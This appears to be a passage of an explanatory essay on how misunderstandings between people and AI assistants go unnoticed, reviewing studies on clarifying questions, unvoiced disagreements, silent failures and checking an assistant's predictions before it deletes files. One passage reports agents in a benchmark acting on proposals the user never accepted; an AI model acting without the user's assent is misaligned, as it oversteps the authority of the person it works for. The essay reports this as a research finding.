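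The experiment also can't show whether questions do more good than harm. Everyone got two faulty answers out of three, whereas in ordinary use a good question should prevent some faults. Suppose that a share p of answers would be faulty without questions and a share q with them. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, people would accept equally many faulty answers either way when

0.52 × q = 0.39 × p, so q = 0.75 × p

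Questions would therefore have to prevent more than a quarter of the faulty answers for people to end up with fewer of them. That seems achievable when a request is badly incomplete, but less so when the model would probably have guessed right without asking.

The faults also broke explicit requirements, rather than coming from a different understanding of a word. Even so, in a pilot with 21 people, only six identified the broken requirement, and only one identified a factual error that contradicted the answer's sources. A different understanding of "superseded" would probably be even harder to spot in a written answer, though a worker who can see the files may find them easier to judge than a travel plan with a list of rules.

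Even people who later said they had noticed a fault left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24 percent of cases. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong left it unchanged in 90 percent. The decisions were hypothetical, though, and people might have acted on more of their suspicions if they were really going to live in the apartment.

### Agreement that hides a difference

Two people can leave a conversation wrongly believing that they understood each other. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, a modern programming library, but the lead meant an older version of Torch that the client still uses. Asking them whether they agreed would not have revealed the misunderstanding, because both would have said yes.

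Their method has a language model read the transcript of a meeting and write multiple-choice questions about what the participants have agreed. Each participant answers separately. If two people choose different options, they may have a disagreement that neither knew about. The researchers tried this on 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. A small model trained for the purpose found an average of 2.89 unvoiced disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed were genuine. Together with two other models, it found 87 distinct disagreements, or nearly five per meeting.

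The questions may have created some of these disagreements. A participant who had never thought about an issue still had to choose an option, and may have formed a view only then. The study didn't follow the projects to see which disagreements would have caused trouble. But participants judged nearly 95 percent of the small model's conflicting questions to be valid, so most of the disagreements it found were probably real.

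GPT-5.4 was better at finding hidden disagreements when it wrote questions for simulated participants to answer than when it was asked directly to list the disagreements. On invented conversations with planted disagreements, its F1 score was 50 percent with the questions and 32 percent with the direct request. When the researchers also gave it the participants' private goals and assumptions, its score rose to 82 percent, so it had mainly lacked information about what each person was thinking. An assistant working with one person has an advantage because it can examine its own interpretation, but it still has to find out the other person's.

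### Why silence passes for understanding

Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, tested whether people would notice a very obvious disruption to their conversations. Forty students chatted by text in pairs for 15 minutes about a cartoon of famous people. Four times, for 30 seconds at a time, the software secretly connected each student to someone discussing a different cartoon. Depending on the analysis, 27 to 42 percent of the students failed to notice.

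The samples were small, and some of those who answered correctly may have been guessing, since six of 20 other students whose conversations had not been crossed thought they had been. But judges who read the transcripts to find the crossed conversations recognised 35 of 40, so the transcripts usually contained enough evidence for someone looking for it. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that people avoid corrections because they can be socially awkward, and that listeners explain away odd remarks because they expect remarks to be relevant. People also overestimate how much others share their concepts, which gives them another reason not to check.

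Micklos and Walker (2020), in *Are people sensitive to problems in communication?*, found that people were more sensitive to misunderstandings. Forty-four pairs took turns describing abstract shapes to each other by text. The person identifying the shape was less confident in rounds that failed, and requests for clarification were a sign of real problems. The purpose of this task was to identify the right shape, whereas the students discussing cartoons could enjoy a conversation that made little sense.

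People may make less effort to repair misunderstandings with machines. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016), people talked to Cleverbot, an early chatbot. Some read its replies on a screen, while others heard a person speak them. People were less likely to try to repair a misunderstanding when they read the replies, and also when they knew that a machine had written them. Both conditions apply to most AI assistants, but current models are much more capable than Cleverbot, so people may treat them differently.

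In real conversations with AI models, users don't point out most failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found a failure in 63 percent of the conversations, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one common type, which they call the silent mismatch, the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, but its reply is so plausible that neither side mentions the mismatch.

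Many users who said nothing may have noticed a bad answer and left, so their silence doesn't prove that they were fooled. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message. In the longer conversations, the share of failures without any sign fell to 50 percent. The researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original messages. The failure rate dropped from 42 percent to below 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures again came without any sign. The lack of signs was nearly inevitable, because the users never saw the new answers and couldn't complain about them.

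The signs that make people feel understood are often poor evidence that they have been. Liang and Banks (2025), in *On the Same Page*, asked 162 ChatGPT users how it had seemed to understand a situation the same way they did. Users mentioned that it knew their acronyms and professional jargon, and that the conversation flowed. An assistant could do all of this and still misunderstand what someone means by "superseded".

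Agents can also mistake silence for assent. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of invented histories in which an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one version and changes the subject in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and otherwise ask. Across four models and several memory systems, agents handled both versions correctly in at most 23 percent of pairs. Even with the complete history, they did so in only 3 to 14 percent.

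Alibaba's Qwen model, using a memory system called Mem0, handled only 13 percent of pairs correctly but carried out just 26 percent of the ignored proposals, so overstepping doesn't explain all its failures. It presumably also asked for permission it already had. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the proposals to the model's memory, it carried out 53 percent of the ignored ones. DeepSeek's model got 7 percent of pairs right with the text alone and 41 percent when its memory also included a note of whether the user had accepted.

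### Restating the request

An assistant could restate a request in its own words before acting. Clark and Brennan distinguish hearing someone's words correctly from understanding what they meant. In one of their examples, a person reads out a book's identification number, "F six two", and the listener repeats it. Repetition is enough there because only the characters matter. But an assistant that replies "I'll delete the superseded drafts" has shown only that it registered the words. If it said "I'll delete every draft that has a later save", the worker could see how it interpreted "superseded" and correct it if necessary.

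Nobody seems to have run a trial of whether this helps people catch a language model's misunderstandings. The nearest evidence is from Merker and colleagues, whose robot received better demonstrations when it explained in one sentence what it was unsure about. Zheng and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since a worker who says yes to a restatement may look less closely at what follows. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions, but warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could discourage people from checking it. They also suggest that the assistant check more carefully the parts of an answer that relate to its questions.

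### Showing borderline cases

Examples depend less on wording. People who used Wang and colleagues' system to define concepts such as "healthy food" said its borderline images helped them clarify their definitions with less mental effort. These reports alone are weak evidence, but the users' classifiers also improved slightly.

Good borderline cases are hard to find. A language model asked to suggest some may overlook one person's peculiar preferences or describe images that don't exist. The system therefore searches widely, sorts similar images into groups, and favours groups in which the user's earlier labels corrected many errors. It also keeps trying groups it has rarely shown. The user's corrections therefore help direct the search, though it still starts from the model's suggestions of what might be ambiguous.

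### Predicting the person's decisions

An assistant can also predict what the person would decide in a new case and let them check the prediction. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that does this for programming. Suppose someone wants a function that accepts lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder writes several candidate programs and asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". A person who wants exactly two groups of letters says no, and TiCoder discards the programs that accept it.

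To choose the next case, TiCoder runs each possible test on all the remaining programs and divides them into those that pass and those that fail:

score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

If ten programs split five and five, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If they split nine and one, the score is 0.11, because one of the two answers eliminates only one program.

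*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that, in a study with 15 programmers, people judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and with less mental effort. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger test that used known correct programs instead of people to answer TiCoder's questions. Within five questions, the accuracy of the code rose by an average of 46 percentage points. The tasks were short programming exercises with a definite right answer. Still, it is encouraging that questions improved people's checking here, when they reduced it in *Is That Clear?*. This is probably because answering a TiCoder question is itself a way of checking the result.

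### Five files

The worker says "delete the old reports", meaning reports on closed projects. The assistant offers only two options, going by date or deleting replaced drafts, so the worker picks the date. Before deleting anything, the assistant chooses five files and predicts whether the worker would delete each one. The third column shows its predictions.

| File | "Old" means replaced | "Old" means before the date | Worker's decision |
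|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Last week's first draft for a running project, since replaced | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| 2. Ten-year-old final report on a running project | Keep | Delete | Keep |
| 3. Ten-year-old final report on a closed project | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| 4. Last month's final report on a project that has just closed | Keep | Keep | Delete |
| 5. Ten-year-old draft for a running project, since replaced | Delete | Delete | Keep |

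The worker disagrees with the predictions for files 2, 4 and 5. Keeping file 1 rules out the reading about replaced drafts, and keeping file 2 rules out the one about dates. These answers show that the worker means something the assistant hasn't considered. The assistant can then ask what files 3 and 4 have in common, and the worker will probably mention that the projects have closed.

TiCoder's rule would pick only files 1 to 3, because the two readings agree about the others. But the readings can share a mistake. For example, a worker who wanted to delete everything from before the date, plus any report on a closed project, would agree with the assistant about every file except file 4. The assistant should therefore also pick some files on which its readings agree, and choose ones that differ in ways neither reading mentions, such as whether the project is still running.

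The worker should decide about each file before seeing the prediction. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment left more than half of the faulty paragraphs unchanged, and a worker may approve a list of sensible-looking predictions in the same way. The test for telling misunderstanding from disregard also hides the predictions from the worker. Fakhoury and colleagues always showed theirs, so we can't tell from their study how much difference hiding them makes. The worker also needs to be able to answer "I haven't decided", or the assistant will record a guess as a firm preference.

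Five matching answers would not make it safe to delete a thousand files. An assistant that is wrong about 20 percent of the files in a large folder would still match the worker on five randomly chosen files about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). Files on which the possible readings disagree are better for discovering which rule the worker has in mind, but estimating how often the assistant is wrong requires a larger random sample, as in the earlier example with 59 files.

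The timing of a check also matters. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people disliked confirming an agent's work only at the end, but one participant said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. For the folder, a sensible time to check is after the assistant has settled on a rule and before it deletes the first file. If the folder contains anything irreplaceable, the worker should also look through the full list.
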